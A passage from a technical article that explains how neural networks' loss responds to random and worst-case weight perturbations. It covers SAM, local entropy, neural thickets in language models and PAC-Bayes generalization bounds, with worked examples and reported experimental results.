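The formula follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For the two-weight network it gives 2√(w₂² × w₁²) = 2, which is the trace at the balanced point (1, 1). The measure thus assigns each model the curvature of its best-balanced version.

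For ReLU classifiers, Ibayashi and colleagues compute the layer traces exactly from first derivatives. On 1,000 examples, this took 0.33 seconds for a convolutional image classifier, against 21 seconds for the direct method. They call their measure, minimum sharpness, ready for practical use, which is fair for classifiers with few classes. But it needs K + 1 passes over the data for K classes, so a ten-class problem takes 11 passes, and a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens would take 100,001. Minimum sharpness also measures curvature at a single point, so when the noise is large it misses the same effects as the ordinary trace.

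### Noise with a fixed spectral norm

All the Gaussian methods treat a layer's noise as a long list of numbers. One can instead treat the noise as a matrix and limit its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Metel (2026), in *Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls*, studies how to draw a matrix uniformly from all those with a spectral norm of at most ρ, so that training with random weight noise can take the structure of layers into account.

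Exact sampling is difficult, and the documentation for one existing package lists long running times when the smaller dimension exceeds 6. Metel proves that as the matrix grows, all its singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors along particular directions) approach ρ. This is the matrix counterpart of Gaussian draws landing in a thin shell. For large matrices, one can therefore use a random matrix whose singular values all equal ρ, which takes little computation to produce from Gaussian draws.

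Gaussian noise stretches vectors less evenly. Metel mentions a 32-billion-parameter model whose largest matrix has 5,120 rows and 25,600 columns. For that matrix, Gaussian noise of the same total length would stretch vectors by factors from about 0.55ρ to 1.45ρ.

When the noise is small, the gap depends only on the covariance of the noise. The entries of a spectral-ball draw are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the draw gives the same gap as Gaussian noise with the same variance. For a large matrix with m columns, where m is the larger dimension, the matching Gaussian has σ = ρ/√m. The method also does not protect against rescaling unless the user makes ρ proportional to the size of each trained matrix. Metel's experiments test the sampler and not the robustness of trained models, so any advantage at larger noise scales is still unproven.

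### Wider networks

Changing a network's width shows how much the result depends on the rule for scaling the noise. If a hidden unit has n inputs, each of typical size 1, then adding independent noise of standard deviation s to its weights changes the unit's total input by about s√n. Suppose the weights have a typical size of 1/√n, as they roughly do at initialization. The table compares layers of 512 and 8,192 units under two scaling rules, with the noise kept the same except where a rule requires it to change.

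| What stays fixed | Noise per weight, 512 units | Noise per weight, 8,192 units | Change in a unit's input, 512 units | Change in a unit's input, 8,192 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.091 |
| Total length of the noise | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Noise relative to weight size | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Depending on the choice of noise, the disturbance to the wide layer is four times as large, a quarter as large, or the same. All three results are correct, but they measure different things.

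Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, observed the second case in trained image classifiers. They measured the distance between two independently trained networks, then moved one of them that far in a random Gaussian direction. As they widened the networks, the damage to accuracy and loss became negligible. Because of weight decay, the distance didn't grow much with width, so a move of similar length was spread over far more weights.

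Ito and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement to the dilution of the noise, and do not treat it as evidence that wide networks are intrinsically flatter. They also found that the randomly displaced copy had nearly the same internal activations as the first trained network, while the second trained network, at the same distance from the first, had quite different ones.

Ahn and colleagues divide the trace by the number of parameters. This corresponds to fixing the total length of the noise, so their measure can make wide networks look flat in the same way.

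### Attention layers

Language models have further symmetries, which do more than stretch and shrink weights. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens as the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K y. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by MW_Q and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every score unchanged. If M is a multiple of the identity, this is the two-weight example again. M can also be a rotation, or it can stretch some directions and shrink others. (Some position encodings act between the two matrices and restrict the choice of M.)

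Noise per weight was the only Gaussian method safe against every rescaling, but rotations affect it. Suppose the query and key weights are both (1, 0), and the loss is half the squared difference between their dot product and 1. At σ = 0.1, noise per weight gives a gap of 0.0100. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees makes all four weights 0.71 and halves the gap to 0.0050, because independent errors in the two entries partly average out. With noise per layer, the gap is 0.0050 before and after the rotation.

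| Noise or measure | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling single units | Rotating queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all weights | changes | changes | same |
| Scaled to initialization | changes | changes | same |
| Relative, per weight | same | same | changes |
| Relative, per filter | same | changes | changes |
| Relative, per layer | same | changes | same |
| Relative flatness of one layer | same | same, after correcting for spread | same |
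| Minimum sharpness | same | changes | same |
| Spectral ball, fixed ρ | changes | changes | same |

The multiplicative noise behind relative flatness gives the same result for every M, not only for rotations, because replacing W_Q by W_Q(I + σA) acts on the input side of the matrix, while M acts on the output side. The same holds for W_K. This noise may be a better default for attention layers than its limited use suggests.

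### When the noise has a known size

Invariance to rescaling is desirable only if the rescaled models are equivalent for the purpose at hand. They are equivalent in performance on new data, which depends only on their outputs, but they may not be equivalent for purposes that involve altering the weights.

Hardware noise, which Ibayashi and colleagues mention as a reason to study this kind of robustness, is the clearest case for applying equal noise to every weight. Suppose a chip adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each stored weight. On that chip, the network at (1, 1) has an average loss of 0.01, and the one at (10, 0.1) has an average loss of 0.50. A measure that gave both networks the same value would hide a real fault in the second. An engineer could fix that fault by rescaling the weights to (1, 1) before loading them, without changing the function the network computes.

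A different chip might first scale each layer so that its largest weight fills the available range. The noise would then be a fixed fraction of that weight, and the two networks would do equally well. Rounding to bfloat16 instead produces an error roughly proportional to each individual weight. In each case, the device determines both the shape of the noise and its σ, provided they are measured after any scaling the device applies.

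Fine-tuning has no such fixed noise, but its effect also depends on the weights themselves. Suppose the target output of the two-weight network changes from 1 to 1.1, and training takes a single gradient step with η = 0.1. From (1, 1), the weights move to (1.01, 1.01) and the output rises to 1.02. From (10, 0.1), they move to (10.001, 0.2) and the output rises to 2.00, even though both networks computed the same function before the update. The second network is more fragile under this kind of training, which raw flatness shows and relative noise per weight would not.

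## What the average leaves out

Two models with the same average loss under weight noise can still differ in how much the worst small change to the weights raises the loss, how many nearby models work as well as the original, and how widely the loss varies between noise draws.

### The worst direction

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that any perturbation δ up to a given length ρ can cause:

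S_ρ(θ) = max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

People usually credit the measure to Keskar and colleagues, who used a version of it in 2017. At the minimum of a quadratic loss, the worst perturbation points along the steepest direction of the Hessian and raises the loss by ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. Noise with the same typical length raises it by ρ²/2 times the average eigenvalue. The worst case therefore exceeds the mean by a factor of

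largest eigenvalue / average eigenvalue.

For the fitted line, with eigenvalues of 11 and 1, this factor is 1.8. For the model with 10,010 parameters it is about 500 (100 divided by 0.2), so a step as long as a typical noise draw raises that model's loss by 50 in a steep direction but by only 0.1 on average.

The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model of the same size has the same curvature, 0.4, in every direction. At σ = 0.01 its gap is 0.2, twice the first model's, but its worst-case rise for a step of length 1 is also 0.2, 250 times smaller than the first model's.

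Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness includes the effect of the slope, which averages out in the gap. At a = 0, b = 0, a step of length 0.1 up the gradient raises the fitted line's loss by about 2.5, while noise with the same typical length raises it by 0.03 on average. A half-trained model can therefore look very sharp by the worst-case measure only because it is on a steep slope.

Sampling more noise is very unlikely to find the worst direction. In the 10,010-parameter model, the most damaging of 1,000 draws typically raises the loss by about 0.20, and the most damaging of a million by about 0.28. The true worst case, at nearly the same distance, raises it by 50.

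*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why the average loss under random noise can be far below the worst loss for a step of the same size. For a small step of length r from a point with gradient g, the largest rise in loss is about r‖g‖. A random step changes the loss by about r‖g‖ times the cosine of its angle with the gradient, and in d dimensions that cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. With 10,010 parameters it is about 0.01, and even the best of a million random steps would reach only about 0.05. These linear changes cancel when averaged over random steps, leaving a mean rise proportional to r², which shrinks much faster than r‖g‖ as the step gets smaller.

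One experiment compared random weight changes with changes chosen from the gradient in a 34-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every weight moved by the same amount, so both kinds of change had the same length. One method picked the sign of each weight's change at random, and the other matched it to the gradient to raise the loss.

| Change in each weight | Accuracy after random changes | Accuracy after gradient-chosen changes |
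|---|---|---|
| none | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.0001 | about 72.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | about 72.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |

At 0.001, random changes made no visible difference to the classifier's accuracy, while changes chosen using the gradient eliminated most of it. Moving only 100 weights by up to 1 each also reduced accuracy to 0.1% when the weights were chosen using the gradient, but left it within 0.1 points of the original when they were chosen at random.

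The gradient method uses one linear approximation, so the worst case is at least as bad as these figures and may be worse. The contrast also varied between tasks. Gradient-chosen changes of 0.01 reduced a translation model's score from 35.33 to 0.17, but raised a small language model's log-perplexity only from 4.25 to 4.52.

Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction in modern language models by repeatedly adjusting a perturbation to raise the loss while keeping its length equal to that of a Gaussian draw. They then moved each model along the resulting direction, and every benchmark score reached its worst value at the smallest step they plotted. A small gap therefore does not show that a model is protected against changes chosen to do harm, although the plots do not show how much smaller a harmful step could have been.

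### What sharpness-aware minimization reduces

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, tries to reduce the worst case during training. Foret and colleagues introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Its objective is

min over θ of max L(θ + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

This equals the ordinary loss plus the worst-case sharpness, just as the averaged loss equals the ordinary loss plus the gap. Solving the inner maximization exactly at every step would take far too long. As *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) sets out, SAM replaces it with a single step up the gradient:

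1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to θ and use that second gradient for an ordinary training step.

SAM takes two gradients per step. It also makes two approximations: it uses the direction of g, which is not exactly the worst direction, and it ignores how the displacement would change with θ. It is therefore not obvious from the objective what SAM actually reduces.

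*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen et al., 2022) proves that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduces the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian when every step uses the whole training set. The weights first follow ordinary gradient descent until they are close to a connected set of minima, then drift along it towards points where that eigenvalue is smaller. The workshop version reports that SAM's two approximations each lead to a wrong conclusion about what it does locally, but that together they happen to give the right one in this full-batch setting.

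The earlier expansion of the gradient at a noisy copy of the weights shows roughly how this works. If we replace the noise with a displacement of length ρ in direction v, the second term becomes ρHv and the third becomes (ρ²/2)∇(vᵀHv).

Near the set of minima, the weights bounce between the sides of the valley, and the gradient lines up with the steepest direction. The second term then keeps changing sign and largely cancels, but the third term remains. With v along the steepest direction, the third term is (ρ²/2) times the gradient of the largest eigenvalue. Training with Gaussian noise has the same third term but averages it over all directions, so the trace replaces the largest eigenvalue.

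SAM also reduces the trace if each step uses a single training example. Near a perfect fit, the loss on an example with one output has curvature in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. Suppose one example has a curvature of 10 along one direction and another has a curvature of 6 along a perpendicular direction. The Hessian of their average loss has eigenvalues of 5 and 3. Full-batch SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue, 5. Single-example SAM reduces the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, the same as the trace of the full Hessian (5 + 3). Since the trace determines the gap for small noise, single-example SAM can end up minimising the average-case loss even though each step targets the worst case.

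Wen et al. think the single-example version probably reduces the kind of sharpness that matters more in practice. Neither result covers the intermediate batch sizes used in real training. The alignment that the full-batch proof needs is also weaker in practice than in theory. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* found that SAM's displacement often aligns poorly with the direction of greatest curvature, which limits how much SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue.

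SAM can still considerably reduce the rise in loss under noise. When Chen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 127 million parameters, noise with σ = 0.035 raised its loss by 4.36 after ordinary training and by 1.93 after training with SAM. Training directly on the averaged loss reduced the rise to 0.41.

### Volume

Local entropy measures how much of the neighbourhood is as good as the centre. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the share of nearby points that are no worse:

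ln P(E(θ + σε) ≤ E(θ)),

where E is the classification error. A smooth loss needs a tolerance added to the right-hand side. Otherwise the share is zero at any minimum that is strictly lower than its surroundings, however flat it may be.

The gap and local entropy can rank two minima differently. Suppose two classifiers make no training errors, only one weight in each matters, and the noise scale is 0.1. Classifier A makes no errors while that weight stays within 0.165 of its trained value, but gets half the examples wrong beyond that. Classifier B makes no errors within 0.01 and gets 2% of the examples wrong beyond that.

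| | Share of draws with no errors | Local entropy | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | −0.11 | 5.0 points |
| Classifier B | 8% | −2.5 | 1.8 points |

A scores better on local entropy, and B scores better on the gap. Which measure is more useful depends on what happens to the damaged models. A manufacturer that tests every chip and throws away the ones that make errors would want A, because it could sell 90% of its chips. If every chip is used untested, B causes fewer errors overall.

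Chaudhari and colleagues' *Entropy-SGD* trains with a smoother version, which weights each nearby point by exp(−L) instead of counting it as good or bad. A slightly more general form makes the relation to the averaged loss clear:

F_β = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βL(θ + σε))].

Here a lower value is better, and β sets how strongly the measure favours the good draws. Entropy-SGD corresponds to β = 1, apart from the sign and a constant. For small β, the formula becomes

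F_β ≈ L_σ − (β/2) Var(L),

where Var(L) is the variance of the loss between draws. At β = 0 it is exactly the averaged loss. As β grows, it gives more credit for good neighbours and penalises bad ones less, until only the best loss within reach of the noise counts. Using the error as the loss, classifier B still comes out ahead at β = 1, with 0.018 against 0.040. At β = 10, classifier A is ahead, with 0.010 against 0.018.

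Volume is also harder to estimate than a mean. Suppose a model keeps its performance only if 1,000 independent components of the noise all stay within their limits, and each does so in 99% of draws. The share of good draws is then 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000. A sample of 100 draws would almost certainly contain no good ones, so the estimated local entropy would be minus infinity. The same 100 draws might give quite a good estimate of the gap if exceeding each limit does little damage.

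### Basins in language models

The basins that Chen and colleagues found in language models, regions where benchmark scores hardly change, can be described by a share or by a mean. They use both. Their strict definition asks in what share of random directions the noise leaves the score exactly as it was. Their soft definition says that a model has a σ-basin if noise of scale σ lowers its average score by no more than a tolerance τ:

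S(θ) − E[S(θ + σε)] ≤ τ,

where S is the benchmark score. The soft definition is simply a limit on the gap, with a score in place of a loss.

According to the paper, the soft definition becomes the strict one as τ approaches zero, provided that noise never improves the score. Without that condition, gains could cancel losses. If noise raised the score by 5 points in half the directions and lowered it by 5 in the other half, the average drop would be zero even though the score changed in every direction.

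If noise never improves the model, a small average drop limits how often serious damage can occur. By Markov's inequality, if the average drop is 1 point, at most one draw in ten can lose 10 points or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. This limit doesn't apply if noise can improve the model, because gains can then offset losses in the average.

To estimate the strict share, Chen and colleagues sample random directions, count how often the score stays the same, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the lowest true share that remains plausible given the count. At their 99% confidence level, 51 unchanged scores in 51 draws show that the share is above 90%, and 1,000 in 1,000 show that it is above 99.4%. The calculation does not depend on the number of parameters, so the method works as well for a model with 7 billion weights as for one with 7,000.

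The guarantee covers random directions only, so a model that passes every random test can still have a ruinous one.

Qwen2.5-7B's safety score measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. For this score, the lower limit on this share falls from the 90% mentioned earlier at σ = 0.01 to 65% at σ = 0.02. These noise scales may be ten times too large, because the paper gives the same safety basin a width of 0.003 in its main text and 0.03 in the appendix that contains the shares. Its table for one random direction also shows the model's coding score falling from 0.88 to 0.45 at a scale of 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. The fall from 90% to 65% as the noise doubles is therefore more reliable than the values of σ.

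The share also leaves out the size of the damage, because one changed verdict is enough to take a direction out of the strict basin. If 35% of directions lose one answer in a hundred, the average score falls by 0.35 points, and if they lose every answer, it falls by 35. Chen and colleagues' soft test puts a limit on the damage. The average safety score was still above 0.9 at the appendix's noise level of 0.03, so assuming that damage grows with the noise, the average drop at 0.02 was below 10 points. If 35% of directions caused that drop, they lost less than 29 points on average.

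Larger models had wider basins. The smallest model tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, had hardly any flat floor. The 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide in σ as the 7-billion-parameter model's, and about four times as wide when measured as distance in weight space, because the same σ moves a model further when it has more weights.

The soft definition also gives a guarantee that holds in every direction, including the worst. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise cannot change by more than about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, however abruptly the score itself changes. This is because moving the centre a short distance shifts the distribution of noisy models only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap.

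A sharper version of the bound uses the average score before the weights move. With σ = 0.003 and an average score of 0.9, moving the weights by 0.003 in any direction leaves an average of at least 0.61. The guaranteed average falls below 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004. A typical noise draw at that σ moves the 7-billion-parameter model by about 250, roughly 65,000 times as far. The bound applies to the average score when new noise is added after the move, so the moved model could do much worse without noise. The average over a large shell therefore only very weakly limits how much a deliberately chosen step can lower the score.

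### Draws that improve the model

The proviso that noise never helps turns out to be doubtful for language models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often a random draw improves a score s by at least a margin m, a quantity they call the solution density:

δ(m) = P(s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m).

At m = 0, the density is the share of nearby points that score at least as well as the centre, so its logarithm is a local entropy for scores. They found that the density rises steadily with model size, for several margins, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters at σ = 0.005. They describe the surroundings of a large pretrained model as a thicket of better solutions, and compare such solutions around a small model to needles in a haystack.

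The improvements were mostly specific to particular tasks. Gan and Isola scored 500 draws on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry, and draws that did well on one task often did badly on another. The rankings of the draws differed more between tasks as the models grew. A mean over all seven tasks would therefore hide most of the noise's effect, because a draw's gain in mathematics and its loss in chemistry cancel out.

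The effect also appears in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. The network was pretrained on various shapes, on straight lines only, or not at all, and 1,000 noisy copies were then tested on how well they could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise barely changed the predictions. After pretraining on varied shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them better than the original's. After pretraining on straight lines only, the original was already nearly perfect, so noise could not improve it. Whether any noisy copies do better than the original therefore depends on how well the original already does the task, as well as on its size.

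Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt. It draws up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers by vote. It uses no gradients, but it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods for the same training computation. Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of the gain comes from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

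Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose all 5,000 copies are equally capable, but their scores on the selection examples vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top-scoring copy will then typically score 11 points above the average and lose that lead on new examples.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of this kind for OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The best single draw gained 11 points on the selection set but only 2.4 on held-out puzzles. On 200 held-out puzzles, the original model scored 67.7%, unselected random draws averaged 69.4%, and selected draws averaged 69.7%.

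Selection therefore added 0.3 points to the score from random noise alone. On average, the random draws scored slightly higher than the original, although 200 puzzles are too few to be sure of a difference of 1.7 points. Sampling error also affects a solution density, because even if noise left every copy as capable as before, many would score at or above the original on a finite test by luck. A margin m well above the sampling error is therefore more informative than m = 0.

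If individual draws are barely better than the original, most of RandOpt's gain must come from the vote. For example, three models that each fail on a different third of the questions have an average accuracy of 67%, but their majority vote gets every question right. The gap measures only the members' average performance, which doesn't determine how well they do together.

Dufour and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving the weights unchanged and giving each copy a fixed random bias on the scores from which the model picks its next token. They then selected and voted as before. On a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to the weights. In a comparison that followed RandOpt's original procedure, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The success of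 voting is therefore not evidence that the surrounding weights contain many experts. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out such experts, and their language experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

Some evidence suggests there is useful structure nearby. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports results for 25 combinations of model and task. The single best draw gains only 1.6 points on average over the original and does worse in nine cases, while the vote of 50 gains 14.4. Individual results vary a lot. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, Zhang and colleagues' selected draw gained 9.6 points on test data, while Dufour and colleagues found a gain of 2.4.

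They then split the high-scoring draws into two halves and compared the directions in which each half varied most. These directions overlapped more than chance would predict in all 25 cases. Dufour and colleagues had found no clustering in the angles between pairs of draws. But any two random vectors in billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a weak shared component shows up only in an analysis of many draws together. Combining 500 draws into one weight change, with better-scoring draws counting for more, improved the original model by 8.1 points on average without voting. Better single models therefore exist near the original, though a random draw is unlikely to be one of them.

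Weighting draws by their scores works because the results contain directional information that the mean discards. For Gaussian noise, an exact identity gives the gradient of the averaged loss:

∇L_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[L(θ + σε) ε].

The formula weights each noise vector by the loss it produced, so directions that raise the loss outweigh those that lower it, and the sum points toward higher loss. Measuring the gap already produces every number the formula needs. With a few dozen draws in billions of dimensions, the estimate is extremely noisy, but saving each draw's random seed and loss, instead of only the mean loss, takes almost no storage and makes this kind of analysis possible later.

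## Does a small gap mean better performance on new data?

A smaller gap usually goes with fewer errors on new images when the models are image classifiers of similar design, trained from scratch on the same images to the same loss. When the models differ in data augmentation, or start from a pretrained network, the relation often disappears and sometimes reverses. Theory gives a reason to expect some link, but it guarantees less than people often think.

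### The shifted-landscape argument

The loss landscapes for training data and new data have minima at different points. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) gives the informal argument for flatness, which is that if the loss hardly rises near the trained weights, it should stay low when new data move the minimum a little.

The gap measures this only if two further conditions hold. The new landscape must have about the same shape as the training landscape, and the shift between them must resemble a random noise vector, no more likely to point in shallow directions than steep ones.

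The fitted line fails the second condition. The training loss has its minimum at a = 1, b = 2, and the loss on the two new points has its minimum at a = 3, b = 1, a distance of √5 away. The average curvature on the new points is 6, so a step of that length in a random direction would raise the loss by ½ × 5 × 6 = 15 on average. The actual rise is only 1, because the shift between the minima is almost along the direction in which the loss curves least.

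Shifts like this are typical because data determine the weights precisely along steep directions and loosely along shallow ones, so weights fitted to different samples differ mostly along the shallow directions. In ordinary linear regression, the higher curvature of a steep direction and the lower variance of the estimate along it cancel. If the labels contain random errors of variance s², fitting d weights to n examples adds about s²d/n to the squared error on new data, regardless of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For example, multiplying one input by 10 makes the curvature along its weight 100 times larger, but it also makes the variance of that weight's estimate 100 times smaller.

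When a network has more weights than training examples, the training data do not determine a single minimum. Some other property has to distinguish the minima that perform well on new data from those that don't, and the size of the gap is one candidate.

### A bound for the noisy model

PAC-Bayes bounds do not need the picture of a shift. They compare two distributions over models: a prior P, chosen before anyone sees the training data, and a posterior Q, which may depend on the data. Here P is Gaussian noise of scale σ around the initial weights θ₀, and Q is the same noise around the trained weights θ. Write R for the risk, the loss over the whole data distribution, and n for the number of training examples. In the version that Jiang and colleagues state, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

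E[R(θ + σε)] ≤ E[L(θ + σε)] + √( (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new data. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, so L and R here are classification errors rather than cross-entropies.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over models v from Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. For these two Gaussians, that logarithm is

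(‖v − θ₀‖² − ‖v − θ‖²) / (2σ²).

On average, ‖v − θ‖² is dσ² and ‖v − θ₀‖² is ‖θ − θ₀‖² + dσ². The dσ² terms cancel, which leaves KL = ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²). The number of parameters, d, no longer appears, so the bound can in principle be useful for a network with far more parameters than examples.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* splits the averaged training loss into the loss of the trained model and the gap. With that split, the bound becomes

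E[R(θ + σε)] ≤ L(θ) + G_σ(θ) + √( (‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The last term is the complexity term. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, the trained weights are a distance of 20 from their initial values, and δ = 0.05.

| σ | KL | Complexity term | Typical distance of noisy copies from θ, with a million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.45 | 100 |
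| 0.5 | 800 | 0.09 | 500 |

At σ = 0.01 the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, and an error rate cannot. At σ = 0.5 the complexity term is small, but the noise moves the weights 25 times as far as training did, and few networks would still work after that. The bound is therefore useful only for a model that tolerates large noise.

To see how much flatness improves the bound, suppose the gap in error grows as Tσ²/2, where T measures curvature. Ignoring the small logarithm, the complexity term in this example is about 0.045/σ. At the σ that minimizes their sum, the two terms add up to about 0.19 times the cube root of T, which is 0.19 for T = 1 and 0.38 for T = 8. T therefore has to fall by a factor of eight to halve this part of the bound. Reducing the distance from initialization by the same factor would cut it to a quarter.

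Picking the best σ after training breaks the rule that the prior must be chosen first. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by allowing for up to 20,000 candidate values, which adds ln 20,000, or about 9.9, alongside the KL term. At σ = 0.5, this raises the complexity term only from 0.0902 to 0.0908.

The bound's constants matter more. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* centres the prior on zero and uses a looser form of the bound, with a factor of 4 in front of the root. For trained weights of length 20, its complexity term would be about 2.5 at σ = 0.1 and 0.51 at σ = 0.5. The paper therefore plots the gap against the KL term for many noise scales and checks whether one model's curve lies below another's, instead of relying on the bound's value.

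### From the noisy model to the trained one

The bound limits the average risk of noisy copies, but people use the model without noise. Getting from one to the other requires the assumption that

R(θ) ≤ E[R(θ + σε)],

meaning that noise doesn't, on average, improve the model on new data. The paper that introduced SAM makes the same assumption, as mentioned earlier. It doesn't follow from the PAC-Bayes theorem, and a small gap on the training data doesn't establish it either.

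Even with the assumption, the result is only an upper bound, so it can't be used to rank models. If the bound is 0.5 for one model and 0.6 for another, their true error rates could still be 0.05 and 0.04. According to Jiang and colleagues, almost all existing bounds are too loose to be informative for current deep-learning tasks. They mention one exception, by Dziugaite and Roy (2017), who searched a large family of Gaussian distributions for the one that gave the best bound.

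The theory shows that a model with low training error, a small gap and a small complexity term must do well on average under noise. Experiments are needed to find out whether the gap alone predicts which of two real networks does better.

### Early experiments on image classifiers

The large comparisons of flatness and test performance date from 2017 to 2023, and their models are small by current standards. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* first compared classifiers trained on images with true labels to classifiers trained on images with random labels. Both reached zero training error, but only those trained on true labels could do well on new images, so the correct ranking was obvious. Worst-case sharpness ranked the larger networks correctly but not the smaller ones, among which those trained on random labels were flatter.

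The gap predicted performance on new data better when combined with the KL term. At a gap of 0.05, for instance, networks trained on random labels had larger weights relative to the noise than networks trained on correct labels. The pattern was the same in a subtler test, where every network fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Networks that had memorised more random labels did worse on new images and had larger weights at a given gap.

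On handwritten digits, networks kept improving on new images as they grew beyond 32 hidden units. The combined measure improved only up to about 128 units, so it could not explain the gains beyond that size.

Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took seven training settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width), chose three values for each, and trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. To compare a measure with the generalization gap, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

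τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is what guessing would give. A τ of 0.3 means the measure orders 65% of pairs correctly.

The overall τ can be misleading, because a measure that depended only on the network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.362 in their experiment. They therefore also report Ψ, which compares only models that differ in a single setting and averages the τ values over all seven settings. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of just 0.11.

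| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, equal on all weights | 0.303 | 0.346 |
| Gaussian noise, scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Worst case, equal limit on all weights | 0.399 | 0.406 |
| Worst case, limit scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, prior at initialization | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, prior at zero | 0.293 | 0.360 |

The first four rows use the inverted form of each measure. Flatness under Gaussian noise was clearly informative, though less so than worst-case flatness. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, with a τ of 0.315 and a Ψ of 0.309 for equal Gaussian noise.

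The PAC-Bayes bound worked out above, with the prior at initialization, ranked the models hardly better than chance, probably because of its distance term. The theorem needs this term to be valid, but the term raises the bound for models whose weights moved further from initialization, and those models tended to generalise better in this experiment (τ = −0.263 for distance as a measure of complexity).

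How well the gap predicted performance on new data also depended heavily on which setting changed. For equal Gaussian noise, τ was 0.744 across learning rates, 0.609 across weight decay and 0.501 across batch sizes, but only 0.056 across network widths and −0.033 across dropout rates. Choosing a dropout rate by the flatness of the result would have worked no better than choosing at random.

To look for something closer to a causal link, Jiang and colleagues measured how much a measure helps predict which of two models generalises better when up to two of their settings are already known. They scored this from 0 to 1, using the least favourable choice of settings. Gaussian flatness scored 0.034 and scaled worst-case sharpness 0.054, while the true generalisation gap with a little noise added scored 0.164. Most of the information in flatness was therefore also available from the settings.

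### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* argues that a theory of generalization should work in every setting it claims to cover, so researchers should look at its worst failures as well as its average success.

They compared pairs of training set-ups that differed in one respect, such as having two layers rather than three. They trained ten networks for each set-up, which gave 100 comparisons per pair, and counted how often a measure ranked the two networks in the wrong order. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. This left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between set-ups that differed in width.

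Across 24 measures and about 1.6 million rankings, every measure had at least one pair of set-ups for which it was wrong every time. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure, with noise scaled to the weights, often predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth occurred on CIFAR-10. Most measures worked well when the amount of training data changed, and measures based on weight size worked best when the learning rate changed.

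This standard suits a theory meant to explain generalization. It is too strict for a practical rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it fails in a few known cases. On average, the flatness measures still did fairly well in this study, as they had for Jiang and colleagues. Anyone using the gap should test it on the kind of change they plan to make, because a good average over learning rates and batch sizes is little evidence that the gap will work for changes in depth.

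### Adversarially trained networks

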